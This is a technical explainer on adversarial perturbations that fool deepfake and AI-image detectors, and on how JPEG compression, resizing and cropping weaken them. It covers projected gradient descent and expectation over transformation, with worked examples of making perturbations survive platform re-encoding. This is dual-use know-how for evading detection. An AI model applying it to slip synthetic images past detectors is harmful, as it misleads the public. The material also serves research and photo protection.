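# Adversarial perturbations that survive compression and social-media re-encoding

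## Deepfake detectors, adversarial perturbations and what happens to a shared file

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image or video, computed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. One common target is the deepfake detector, a model that estimates whether an image or video is genuine or was made by an image generator or face-swapping program. A change of a few brightness levels per pixel, which a viewer may well not notice, can make a detector label a generated portrait as a photograph.

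Researchers have known since about 2013 that adversarial perturbations can fool image classifiers, and studies of deepfake detectors followed around 2020. Many of these experiments pass the perturbed file straight to the detector. Social platforms, however, usually shrink, crop and compress uploaded images, and each of these operations alters the pixels on which the perturbation depends. An attack that works almost every time in the laboratory may therefore fail on the copy that the public sees.

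### From a picture to a score

Detectors for face-swapped video usually analyze only the face. In *Adversarial Deepfakes*, Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2020) describe the usual two steps. A face tracker finds the box around the face in each frame, and a neural network then classifies the cropped and resized face. The network outputs two raw scores, called logits, one for "fake" and one for "real", and the higher score determines the label. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Most of these detectors classify each frame separately, but some use a short sequence of frames.

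Detectors for wholly generated images usually take the entire image and output a single number. In *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, Carlini and Farid (2020) treat this number as a score that rises with the likelihood that the image is fake, and any image that scores below a threshold passes as real. The threshold depends on how many false alarms the operator can tolerate. Carlini and Farid accept false alarms on 5% of real images and consider even that rate high, given how few images in circulation are synthetic. Because thresholds differ, researchers often report the AUC (area under the curve) instead, which is the probability that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen real image. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1.0, and random guessing gives 0.5.

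The margin is the distance between an image's score and the dividing line. For a detector with two logits, it is the fake logit minus the real one. If a frame gets 4.0 for "fake" and 1.0 for "real", the margin is 3, which softmax turns into a probability of about 95% that the frame is fake. To pass as real, the frame needs a margin below zero. Frames with margins of −0.1 and −6 are both labelled "real", but almost any disturbance could push the first back across the line. The margin also applies to detectors that output a single number. In *Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*, Guillaro, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) write the score as the logarithm of the odds that the image is synthetic, with zero as the dividing line.

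### The perturbation and its budget

To a computer, a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels is a list x of 150,528 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. The perturbation δ is a second list of the same length, and the detector receives the sum x + δ. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) calls the altered input an adversarial example and the attack an evasion attack.

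The perturbation budget limits the size of δ, which is usually measured in one of two ways. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single colour value. A budget of ε = 8/255 lets every colour value rise or fall at once, each by at most eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an L2 budget allows a large change in one spot if the rest of the picture hardly changes. Neither norm measures what a viewer notices, as Carlini and Farid concede.

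In their own experiment, Carlini and Farid found that very small changes to an image can fool a detector. On a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1, an L2 change of 0.02 cut the share of fakes that the detector caught to 50%, and a change of 0.1 cut it to 0.1%. Spread evenly over the image, 0.02 is little more than a hundredth of one brightness level per value. An ordinary image file can only store whole levels, so when they saved the result as a PNG, a lossless format, rounding alone erased the perturbation. They then allowed only whole-level changes, and found that flipping the lowest bit in 1% of the pixels still made half of the fakes pass as real. Those images could be saved as PNG, or even JPEG, and still fool the detector.

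### Computing it

Random noise of the same size does far less damage. An attacker instead works out, for each colour value, whether raising or lowering it would push the detector towards the wrong answer. The standard recipe is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out in the form that most later work uses. Written for the perturbation, one step is:

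δ ← clip( δ + α · sign( ∇L(x + δ) ), −ε, ε )

- L is the loss, a number that grows as the detector's answer gets worse. For a fake frame and a two-logit detector, the real logit minus the fake logit will do.
- ∇L is the gradient of the loss. For every colour value it gives the rate at which L would grow if that value rose slightly.
- "sign" throws away the size of each rate and keeps only its direction, so every value with a nonzero rate gets a push of the same strength.
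- α is the step size, the strength of that push.
- "clip" cuts any change that has left the range from −ε to ε back to the nearest limit. This is the projection in the method's name.
- The arrow means that the new δ replaces the old one, after which the calculation starts again.

Suppose the budget is eight levels and the step is two. If a colour value is already seven levels above the original and its gradient still points upwards, the step would take it to nine, and clipping returns it to eight. Implementations also keep x + δ within the range a pixel can hold.

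The older fast gradient sign method takes a single step of the full size ε. With either method, a step raises the loss by approximately α times the sum of all the absolute gradient values, and even a small image has 150,528 terms in that sum. However, a single step is a crude test of a model's robustness. According to *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025), a strong PGD attack can need up to thousands of iterations to measure robustness accurately.

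People can use the same formula to protect their own photographs. They replace the detector with a face recogniser or an image editor, change the loss to match, and perturb the photographs so that the recogniser fails to match them or the editor produces unusable images. Carlini and Farid mention early work on disrupting image editors. These protective perturbations go through the same uploads as an evader's. Compression that erases a perturbation helps whoever runs a detector, but it leaves the owner of a protected photograph exposed.

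### What the attacker has to know

Computing ∇L exactly requires access to the model's internals. NIST calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data, and regards this as a worst-case test. A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge and can at most submit images and see the outputs. If the outputs include scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient. Hussain and colleagues do this by repeatedly adding random noise to a frame and measuring how the probability changes. If the model returns only the final label, the search is harder. The attacker can also avoid queries entirely by computing the perturbation on their own detector and hoping that it transfers to the target. Carlini and Farid did this with a noticeably worse detector they had built themselves, and the target's AUC still fell from 0.96 to 0.22,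 compared with 0.0005 under their strongest white-box attack.

Those detectors date from 2020. For *RAID*, a set of test images, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) computed perturbations against seven detectors at once, then tested the images on five recent detectors that were not used in the attack. At ε = 16/255, these five lost between 20% and 81% of their AUC, and one dropped from 0.93 to 0.34. This limit allows large changes, and Eddoubi and colleagues do not claim that they are invisible.

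Detectors that don't use a trained classifier are vulnerable too. Some newer ones run a picture through an image generator's autoencoder, which encodes the image compactly and rebuilds it, and measure how much the rebuilt version differs from the original. Autoencoders rebuild generated pictures more faithfully than photographs, so a small difference suggests a fake. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, computed perturbations that enlarge the difference. All three detectors they tested became markedly worse at separating fakes from photographs, and the effect persisted after compression and blurring, though the test used only 300 synthetic and 100 real images. The distinction between white-box and black-box attacks largely disappears here, because anyone who generated the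 picture with an open model already has the autoencoder that the detector relies on.

### The path of a shared file

Suppose someone generates a portrait, adds a perturbation and saves the file, which rounds every pixel value to a whole number. When they upload it, the platform decodes the file into pixels, may shrink or crop the picture, and compresses it again, typically as a JPEG. This decoding and recompression is called re-encoding. Other users see and download only the re-encoded copy. One of them trims the edges and posts it on another platform, which re-encodes it again.

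To study how reposting affects detection, Guillaro and colleagues gathered 9,646 copies of 162 viral images from the web. About half of the copies were cropped, and most of the JPEGs had a quality factor (the 1-to-100 setting for how coarsely the format stores an image) of roughly 70 to 95. The researchers also simulated reposting under controlled conditions by making four copies of each clean image, then two copies of each copy, until five generations had produced 124 versions. Each copy was randomly cropped, resized and compressed. Detector scores for real and fake images overlapped more with every generation, so a detector can give two copies of one picture quite different scores. This happened even though no one had added adversarial perturbations to the images.

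Platforms process shared files differently and mostly keep the details private, but Dell'Anna, Montibeller and Boato (2025) inferred some of them in *TrueFake* by uploading images to Facebook, X and Telegram and downloading the results.

The maker adds the perturbation before the first upload, and a detector can run at several points after that. A scan of the incoming file covers the perturbation as the maker saved it, while a scan of the platform's stored copy covers only what re-encoding has left. Carlini and Farid imagine a platform that checks profile photos on upload and a fact-checking organisation that goes back over old news pictures. People outside the platform normally have only the public copy. Ricker, Assenmacher and colleagues (2024) took that into account in *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World*, when they searched Twitter for generated profile pictures. They uploaded real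 and generated faces as profile images, downloaded them again and used the results as labelled data, which improved detection under realistic conditions.

Whether the large platforms scan the original upload or the re-encoded copy does not seem to be public knowledge. This matters because a perturbation might let a fake pass a scan of the original upload and then be destroyed by re-encoding. Anyone who later checked the public copy could then easily detect the fake, but many people may already have seen it.

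Describing an attack on a shared file takes two success rates. The first is the share of perturbed files that fool the model before re-encoding, and the second is the share that still fool it after a platform, or a program that imitates one, has compressed them again. If a detector catches 100 unperturbed fakes, but 95 get past it with the perturbation and 30 still do after re-encoding, the rates are 95% and 30%. Even the 30% may overstate the perturbation's effect. Carlini and Farid note that resizing, cropping or recompression alone often lowers the detection rate for fakes by more than ten percentage points, so a fair test also re-encodes the unperturbed fakes and counts how many get past the detector.

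An attack's success rate can fall sharply when the video is compressed. Hussain and colleagues averaged 99.05% when they saved their videos with uncompressed frames, but they report that the same perturbations were not robust to video compression. Their basic attack stops altering a frame as soon as the detector classifies it as real, which probably leaves many frames barely past the detector's threshold.

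*RAID* reports more mixed results. Eddoubi and colleagues saved their images as PNGs and did not try to make the perturbations survive anything else. In a side test, they compressed some of the images as JPEGs at quality 75, using attacks that left out the detector under test. Their "attack success rate" is the percentage of its AUC that a detector loses, not a share of files. For three detectors built on CLIP, a large model trained on images with their captions, compression reduced the loss at ε = 16/255 from 86.5–97.6% to 45.2–67.2%. For the four built on convolutional networks, the loss hardly changed, going from 54.7–87.0% to 55.6–83.2%.

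## How JPEG, resizing and cropping remove a perturbation

JPEG makes files smaller by storing fine detail and fine variations in colour less precisely, because people see both poorly. An adversarial perturbation also has to be hard to see, so much of it often lies in the part of a picture that JPEG stores least accurately. The overlap is only partial, so a perturbation that is strong or smooth enough can survive compression.

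### What a JPEG encoder does

The format goes back to ITU's *Digital Compression and Coding of Continuous-Tone Still Images* (1992), a standard from the United Nations agency for telecommunications. A typical encoder works in this order:

1. It converts each pixel's red, green and blue values into one brightness value (luminance) and two colour-difference values (chrominance). Apart from small rounding errors, a decoder can reverse this.
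2. It averages the two colour channels over neighbouring pixels, often in groups of 2 × 2, and keeps only the averages. This is chroma subsampling, and any differences within a group disappear for good.
3. It cuts each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 values, starting at the top left corner. Nothing is lost here.
4. It applies a discrete cosine transform (DCT), which turns the 64 values of a block into 64 coefficients. Each coefficient gives the strength of one wave pattern, from a uniform patch to something close to a checkerboard. The transform is reversible.
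5. It divides each coefficient by a number called the quantization step. Division alone loses nothing.
6. It rounds the result to the nearest whole number. Most of the loss happens here.

A final lossless stage compresses the whole numbers. To display the picture, a decoder multiplies each number by its step, reverses the transform, spreads the colour averages back over the pixels and rounds the pixel values.

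Chroma subsampling can erase part of a perturbation before the encoder rounds any coefficient. Suppose the perturbation raises a colour channel by 3 in two of four neighbouring pixels and lowers it by 3 in the other two. The average of the four does not change, so the stored file contains no trace of the perturbation in that channel.

The signs of the changes to red, green and blue determine how much of a perturbation ends up in the chrominance channels. If all three colours rise by two levels, brightness rises by two and chrominance doesn't change. If red and blue rise by two while green falls by two, brightness drops by only about a third of a level, and nearly all of the change is in chrominance.

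### A rounding example

The edition of the standard published by ISO/IEC (1993) defines quantization in two lines. With S for the coefficient and Q for the step:

stored number = round( S / Q )

decoded coefficient = stored number × Q

If the quantization step is 10 and a coefficient is 22, the encoder stores 2 and the decoder returns 20. If a perturbation raises the coefficient by 2, to 24, the encoder still stores 2, so the change is lost. If it raises the coefficient by 4, to 26, the encoder stores 3 and the decoder returns 30, so a change of 4 becomes a change of 10 in the decoded value.

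The outcome depends on where the original coefficient lies. If many coefficients are spread evenly between 15 and 25, adding 4 pushes 40% of them past the boundary at 25. After rounding, those coefficients change by 10 and the rest don't change, so the average change is still 4. In busy parts of a picture, then, rounding may not weaken a perturbation on average, but it does scramble it, because some of the changes that the attacker computed to work together disappear and others come out too large.

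With a step of 10, the encoder turns every coefficient between −5 and 5 into zero. A coefficient that starts at 1 therefore still becomes zero if the perturbation adds less than 4, and few other coefficients near zero are close enough to the boundary to make up for the lost change. In ordinary photographs, most high-frequency coefficients are near zero because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar.

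### Why fine patterns disappear first

For a block of pixel values s(x, y), with x and y running from 0 to 7, the DCT coefficient for horizontal frequency u and vertical frequency v is:

S(u, v) = ¼ · C(u) · C(v) · Σ s(x, y) · cos( (2x + 1)uπ / 16 ) · cos( (2y + 1)vπ / 16 )

The sum covers all 64 pixels. C is 1/√2 when the frequency is zero and 1 otherwise.

Suppose an attacker can change each pixel's brightness by up to two levels. To move one coefficient as far as possible, the attacker raises every pixel where that coefficient's wave pattern is positive and lowers every pixel where it is negative. For the lowest frequency (u = v = 0), the pattern is uniform, so all 64 pixels rise by 2 and the coefficient rises by 64 × 2 / 8 = 16. For the highest (u = v = 7), the same budget moves the coefficient by about 13. The other coefficients fall between these limits, so the budget can move every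 coefficient by almost the same amount.

The quantization steps vary much more. ITU lets encoders choose their own table of steps, but many have adopted its example table for luminance, which has values from 10 to 121. ITU says that halving these values usually gives a picture nearly indistinguishable from the original. In the most common software convention, a quality factor of 75 halves them.

| Luminance coefficient | Largest change at two levels per pixel | Step at quality 75 | Change as a multiple of the step |
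|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest frequency (0, 0) | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| Middle frequency (3, 3) | about 13 | 15 | 0.9 |
| Highest frequency (7, 7) | about 13 | 50 | 0.3 |

If the perturbation brightens a whole block by two levels, the lowest-frequency coefficient moves by exactly two quantization steps and the change survives intact. The encoder stores the highest-frequency coefficient as zero unless its magnitude is at least 25. If that coefficient starts near zero, adding 13 to it has no effect on the decoded block.

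An attacker cannot reach these maximum changes at all frequencies at once. The DCT preserves the sum of squares, and changing each of 64 pixels by two levels gives a total of 64 × 4 = 256. If that total is spread evenly over the 64 coefficients, each one moves by 2. The smallest luminance step at quality 75 is 5, so even with that step a coefficient near zero would round back to zero. Concentrating the same total in a few low frequencies can make the changes large enough to survive rounding.

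JPEG removes more of a perturbation from the colour channels than from the brightness channel. Subsampling first removes the finest colour variation, and quantisation then uses large steps on what remains. In ITU's example table for chrominance, 51 of the 64 steps are 99, or about 50 at quality 75.

Experiments support this explanation. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) compares JPEG with JPEG 2000, a newer format that uses wavelets instead of 8 × 8 cosine blocks. Both formats helped a classifier recognise perturbed images, and JPEG 2000 helped more, especially at high compression. The paper attributes the improvement mainly to suppressing high-frequency content, which both formats do.

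Low-frequency changes are harder to remove. Coarser quantization steps would remove them but also damage the picture, as Prakash, Moran and colleagues point out in *Protecting JPEG Images Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018). They attacked ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, and compressed 300 perturbed images. At the most favourable compression level, ordinary JPEG brought accuracy to 52%. Their own encoder, which compresses the background more heavily than the main object, reached 82%. Much of the perturbation lay outside the object, where heavy compression did little harm to recognition.

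### Resizing and cropping

The finest pattern a digital picture can hold alternates from pixel to pixel. A picture with half the width and height can only hold patterns at least twice as coarse, measured in the original pixels. Good resizing software therefore averages neighbouring pixels, which blurs away patterns too fine for the smaller picture. This is called low-pass filtering because it keeps slow variations and removes rapid ones.

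Averaging 2 × 2 groups of pixels reduces a perturbation to zero if it alternates between +2 and −2 from one pixel to the next, but leaves it at 2 if it adds 2 across a wide area. If the signs are random, the typical size falls from 2 to 1. Some software instead keeps one pixel in four, which discards three quarters of the changes and leaves the rest at full size. Enlarging the picture afterwards does not restore what either method removed.

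Shrinking an image can also make a perturbation less likely to survive the next JPEG compression, because it moves the perturbation to higher DCT frequencies, which JPEG generally quantizes more coarsely. For example, a purely horizontal wave that repeats every eight pixels repeats every four once the image is half as wide, and its luminance quantization step at quality 75 rises from 5 to 12. A pattern smooth enough to survive compression at the original size may therefore be lost after resizing.

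Detectors usually resize their input too, and an attacker can account for that when computing the perturbation. But the platform resizes the image first, so the perturbation is resized twice instead of once. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) reports a related effect in experiments with cameras. Changing the distance between the camera and a perturbed object changed the pattern of pixels in the image, which severely disrupted most attacks.

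Cropping removes the perturbation from the trimmed area and leaves the remaining pixel values unchanged, but it can shift those pixels relative to the JPEG block grid. JPEG blocks start at the top left corner, so trimming three columns from the left moves every block boundary three pixels relative to the picture. The encoder then computes coefficients from different groups of pixels, and a change that would have crossed a rounding boundary in the old grid may fall short in the new one. Trimming eight columns keeps the luminance blocks aligned, but if the colour channels are stored at half resolution, it takes sixteen to keep the chrominance blocks aligned too.

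Cropping also changes the detector's input. A detector that takes the whole image stretches the cropped picture to its usual input size, which enlarges and shifts the perturbation. A detector that first locates and cuts out the face should be less sensitive to trimmed edges, because it still finds the same face, although the box around it may move by a few pixels.

In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017), Guo, Rana and colleagues tested an extreme form of cropping. They perturbed 224 × 224 images to fool ResNet-50, took 30 random crops of 90 × 90 pixels from each, enlarged the crops to full size and averaged the network's predictions. Without any transformation, the attacks succeeded almost every time. With the crops, the network classified 40–60% of the images correctly, compared with an expected maximum of 76%. Guo and colleagues conclude that adversarial perturbations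 are sensitive to changes in position and scale. They also note that the network had seen randomly cropped and rescaled images in training, which probably helped. A single crop by a platform is likely to have a smaller effect, because the detector would not be averaging its predictions over 30 crops.

### The first measurements, 2016–2017

The early experiments used classifiers that name the object in a photograph, not deepfake detectors. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced a measure for them called the destruction rate. Let X be an original image, X′ its perturbed version and T a transformation such as JPEG. C equals 1 if the classifier gives the correct label and 0 if it does not. Summing over all images in the test:

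d = Σ C(X) · [1 − C(X′)] · C(T(X′)) / Σ C(X) · [1 − C(X′)]

The denominator is the number of images that the classifier got right until the perturbation fooled it. The numerator is the number of those images that it gets right again after the transformation. In the earlier example, where 95 perturbed fakes got past a detector and 30 still did after re-encoding, the destruction rate is 65/95, or 68%.

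The formula leaves out images that the classifier already got wrong, which makes it better than a raw count of errors. But like the success rate after re-encoding, it includes errors that the transformation alone would have caused. In one of the sets that Kurakin and colleagues printed and photographed with a phone, accuracy on the unperturbed images also fell, from 85.3% to 79.8%.

A perturbation that fools a classifier with high confidence in the original file may not survive being printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues compared the single-step fast gradient sign method with iterative attacks, at a budget of 16 levels and with about 100 images per test. On randomly chosen images, printing and photographing destroyed 12.5% of the single-step perturbations and 40.4% of those from their basic iterative method. When they used only images that had fooled the classifier with at least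 80% confidence, the single-step rate fell to 5.1%, as one would expect, but the iterative rate rose to 60.0%. Their explanation is that iterative attacks often reach high confidence through delicate combinations of pixel changes, which the camera disturbs.

They also applied simpler transformations to 1,000 images at the same budget. Changing brightness and contrast destroyed less than 5% of the perturbations from the single-step and basic iterative methods. Blur, noise and JPEG destroyed far more, up to 80–90% for iterative attacks, but none of them destroyed every perturbation.

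Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, varied the size of the perturbation while keeping JPEG quality fixed at 75. They ran the single-step attack on every image in the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and classified the results with OverFeat, a network that labelled 58% of the unperturbed images correctly.

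| Budget per colour value | Accuracy before JPEG | Accuracy after JPEG | Share of lost accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 level | 23% | 48% | 71% |
| 5 levels | 11% | 26% | 32% |
| 10 levels | 9% | 17% | 16% |

The last column is calculated from the others. At one level, for example, the attack lowered accuracy by 35 percentage points and compression restored 25 of them. JPEG reversed most of the damage from the smallest perturbation but little of the damage from the largest, which Dziugaite and colleagues describe as barely visible to an untrained eye.

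A control experiment showed that JPEG helped because of the particular direction in which it moved the pixels, not just the size of the change. The researchers took the change that JPEG had made to each perturbed image, shuffled its values into random positions and added the result to the perturbed image. At a perturbation budget of one level, this lowered accuracy from 23% to 7%.

Dziugaite and colleagues had expected something like this because image collections such as ImageNet consist of JPEG files. A classifier trained on them learns about pictures that JPEG can produce, and a perturbation will almost certainly move an image outside that set. Compressing it again might move it back. If JPEG has already compressed a picture with the same steps and the same block grid, its coefficients sit almost exactly on multiples of the steps, so a second compression removes nearly any change smaller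 than half a step. This explanation does not fit their experiment, however, because they rescaled and cropped the photographs before perturbing them. They wrote that they did not yet understand why compression reversed small perturbations.

Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2017), in *Keeping the Bad Guys Out*, argued instead that JPEG should remove adversarial perturbations because it discards detail that people do not notice, which includes the perturbations. They varied the JPEG quality factor on 32 × 32 images from CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs scaled to 48 × 48. Stronger compression at first removed more of the adversarial effect, but past a certain point errors increased again, which they attributed partly to the visible damage JPEG does at low quality.

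DeepFool is an attack that looks for the smallest change that will alter an image's label. On CIFAR-10, the steepest improvement against it came at quality 100, where JPEG hardly rounds the coefficients. Das and colleagues suggest that DeepFool mainly alters the colour channels, which their encoder subsampled at every quality setting. Another possible explanation is that saving the images rounded their pixel values to whole levels, as happened to Carlini and Farid's smallest perturbations.

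Das and colleagues retrained their network at nine JPEG quality settings, from 100 down to 20, and had all nine versions vote on nine compressed copies of each image. In their best-known results, on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy from 29.0% to 79.6% under the single-step attack and from 27.4% to 82.7% under DeepFool. They had computed the perturbations against the original network, so these gains combine the effects of JPEG, retraining, voting and imperfect transfer between models.

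Compression was appealing as a defence largely for practical reasons. Das and colleagues stress that JPEG software is everywhere, and that a defender can use it without knowing anything about the model or the attack. Guo and colleagues saw a further advantage in transformations that an attacker cannot easily differentiate, since the usual attacks need a gradient. But when they retrained networks on JPEG images and computed new perturbations against those networks, compression at quality 75 was a weak defence, even though the attack did not account for it. Cropping worked better, with 41–50% of perturbed images classified correctly, compared with 65% of clean ones. They suspected this was because the crops were random, whereas JPEG always changes a given file in the same way.

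Shin and Song soon demonstrated adversarial examples that survive JPEG, according to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018). An attack can also survive compression without being designed to. In *Adversarial Attacks on Face Detectors using Neural Net based Constrained Optimization* (2018), Bose and Aarabi trained a network to generate perturbations that stop a program from finding faces in a picture. Their attack left only 0.5% of the faces detectable, and JPEG at quality 75 raised that to just 5.0%. At the same quality setting, Dziugaite and colleagues had recovered most of the accuracy lost to a one-level perturbation.

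## Expectation over transformation

An attacker who expects a picture to be compressed, resized or cropped can include those operations when computing the perturbation. The standard method is expectation over transformation (EOT). *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for printed objects that a camera may photograph from any angle, but it suits any change that the attacker can simulate. EOT optimizes the perturbation to fool the model on average over many randomly altered copies of the picture, whereas projected gradient descent (PGD) optimizes it for one exact set of pixel values.

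### The objective and the update

The attacker begins by choosing T, a distribution of transformations. A single draw from it, t, is a complete treatment of the picture, such as shrinking it to 80% and then trimming 3% off the left edge. As before, x is the picture, δ the perturbation and L a loss that grows as the detector's answer gets worse. The goal is to

maximize over δ: E[ L( t(x + δ) ) ], with t drawn from T and every value of δ between −ε and ε

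E is the expected value, the average over all possible draws weighted by their probability. If T contains only the transformation that leaves the picture unchanged, this is the ordinary PGD objective.

Athalye and colleagues wrote the objective slightly differently. They wanted the classifier to give one particular wrong label y, and instead of capping the change to each pixel they charged a price for visible differences:

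maximize over x′: E[ log P( y | t(x′) ) − λ · d( t(x′), t(x) ) ]

Here x′ is the perturbed picture and P is the probability that the classifier assigns to the label. d is the distance between the two pictures after the transformation, measured in a colour space where equal distances look roughly equal to people, and λ is the weight given to that distance. For a detector with only two labels, aiming for a particular wrong label is the same as aiming for any wrong label.

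T usually contains far too many transformations to try them all, so the attacker estimates the average from n random draws. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, a study of defences against adversarial perturbations, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) note that the gradient of the expected value equals the expected value of the gradient. One step therefore only has to average n gradients:

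δ ← clip( δ + α · sign( (1/n) · Σ ∇L( tᵢ(x + δ) ) ), −ε, ε )

The gradient is with respect to δ, so it covers the transformation as well as the detector.

Suppose n is 4. The attacker adds the current perturbation to the picture and makes four copies, then shrinks one, brightens one, shifts one and crops one. The detector scores all four. The attacker then works backwards through the detector and each transformation to find how a small increase in each colour value of the full picture would change each of the four losses. For one colour value, the rates of change might be 0.4, −0.1, 0.2 and 0, where the last is zero because the crop removed that pixel. Their average is 0.125, so the attacker raises the value by α, or as far as the budget allows, even though this slightly weakens the attack on the brightened copy. The next iteration starts with four new random transformations.

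EOT depends on drawing fresh random transformations at each step. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined a defence that randomly rescales and pads each picture before classifying it. Its designers had attacked it with perturbations computed over a small, fixed set of random patterns, and the classifier still labelled 32.8% of the pictures correctly. The designers dismissed a larger attack as computationally impossible. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that the perturbations had overfitted to the fixed patterns. With EOT, they reduced accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. EOT also defeated the random cropping that Guo and colleagues had found more robust than JPEG. The attacker doesn't need to predict the defender's crop if the perturbation works for most crops.

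### The printed turtle and baseball

Athalye and colleagues first tested EOT on flat pictures in simulation. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs, chose a random wrong label for each, and sampled transformations that rescaled, rotated, shifted, brightened or darkened the picture and added noise. Over 1,000 new transformations per picture, the classifier gave the perturbed pictures the chosen wrong label 96.4% of the time on average. It labelled the unperturbed photographs correctly 70.0% of the time under transformation, so the transformations alone caused many errors, but they almost never produced the chosen label.

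For solid objects, the transformation was the whole process of rendering a textured 3D model from a random viewpoint. Across 200 combinations of object and wrong label, the average success rate was 83.4%, with some combinations far below that. The researchers then 3D-printed two of the objects, after adding camera noise, lighting changes and the printer's colour errors to the distribution. They photographed each from 100 viewpoints:

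| Printed object | Chosen wrong label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle, to be labelled "rifle" | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball, to be labelled "espresso" | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier recognised unperturbed prints of both objects every time. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation of printing and photography was crude, but the perturbations still worked in real photographs. None of their transformation distributions included JPEG compression, whose rounding step has no useful gradient to average.

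### An example with two frequencies

A detector with just two inputs shows what averaging does to a perturbation. One input is the strength of a low-frequency pattern in the picture and the other that of a high-frequency pattern. The detector's score moves by

1 × (low-frequency change) + 3 × (high-frequency change)

and the attacker must move it by 1. Half the time, sharing the picture removes the high-frequency change completely. The length of a perturbation is its L2 norm.

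| Perturbation | Low | High | Length | Movement if nothing is removed | Movement after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack, just large enough for the original file | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Ordinary attack, enlarged to survive removal | 1 | 3 | 3.16 | 10 | 1 |
| Averaged gradient, enlarged to survive removal | 1 | 1.5 | 1.80 | 5.5 | 1 |
| Smallest perturbation that works in both cases | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

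The ordinary attack follows the gradient (1, 3), so most of its perturbation goes into the high frequency, where the detector is most sensitive. Once the high frequency is removed, changing it has no effect, so the gradient becomes (1, 0). The average of the two gradients is (1, 1.5). Following this average shifts the perturbation towards the low frequency and cuts the length it needs to survive the removal from 3.16 to 1.80.

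Even the best robust perturbation is about three times as long as the one that only has to fool the detector on the original file. Athalye and colleagues also found in their experiments that a wider range of transformations generally required a larger perturbation. The shift towards lower frequencies also appears in practice. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) describes a protective perturbation that is built to survive JPEG and has most of its energy in low and middle frequencies.

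### Success on average and success every time

The averaged gradient still puts some of the perturbation into the high frequency, where it is wasted, because the average keeps rising when the attacker improves a case that has already succeeded. The average can also hide a failure. A perturbation of (0.31, 0.46), with a length of only 0.55, moves the score by 1 on average. That average combines a change of 1.69 when nothing is removed with a change of 0.31 when the high frequency is removed, so the perturbation fails on half of the shared copies.

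One remedy is a loss that counts only the shortfall:

shortfall = max( 0, 1 − movement )

The attacker now minimizes the average shortfall. The perturbation starts at zero and grows in small steps, first in the direction (1, 1.5) because both cases still fall short. At about (0.18, 0.27), the score moves by 1 when nothing is removed, so that case has no shortfall and contributes no gradient. From there, only the low frequency grows, and the perturbation ends at (1, 0.27) with a length of 1.04, close to the best possible length of 1. In practice, an attacker would probably aim for a score change somewhat above 1, since a copy that only just succeeds in simulation may fail if the real platform differs slightly.

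Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, perturbed small CIFAR-10 pictures and tested each one in six versions: unaltered, flipped horizontally, flipped vertically, with changed brightness, with changed tone curve, and cropped. When every version had equal weight, as in plain EOT, the perturbations fooled four networks on 85–91% of the versions, but fooled them on all six versions of the same picture only 56–72% of the time.

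Their alternative adjusts the weights after each step of the attack, giving more weight to the versions on which the attack is doing worst. A penalty keeps the weights from settling on a single version. The change raised the share of pictures that fooled the network in all six versions to 60–77%, but made the attack slightly less effective on the easy cases. For one network, the share of cropped pictures it still labelled correctly fell from 20.0% to 16.8%, while the share of unaltered ones rose from 10.8% to 12.1%.

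Average success may be enough for someone evading a detector, because they can generate another fake if one fails. The owner of a protected photograph has more reason to care about the worst case, because someone can misuse the picture if the protection fails on even one copy.

### Choosing the transformations

EOT prepares a perturbation only for the transformations the attacker included, and Athalye and colleagues state that it gives no guarantee outside that distribution. If the sharing step in the two-frequency example removed the low frequency instead, the perturbation (1, 0) would have no effect at any size. A perturbation prepared for rotation and lighting changes may likewise fail after JPEG compression.

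A distribution can also include the right kinds of change but vary them too little. Using one fixed resize followed by one fixed crop can easily lead to overfitting to that exact sequence. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) describes an attack that avoids this by varying the size, the crop position and the interpolation method (the rule for computing new pixels from old ones). Researchers use very different ranges. In *AdvScene* (2026), a study of adversarial patches in physical scenes, the weak version of EOT rotates the view by up to 5° and rescales it by up to 5%, while the strongest rotates it by up to 30° and rescales it to between 60% and 140%. Perturbations from two papers that both report using EOT may therefore have been optimized for very different conditions.

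If the distribution of transformations is too wide, the perturbation is optimized to survive changes that never happen. A perturbation for social media gains little from surviving a 30° rotation, and this added robustness may require making it larger or weaker against compression. At the extreme, no perturbation can survive, as in Athalye and colleagues' example of a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value.

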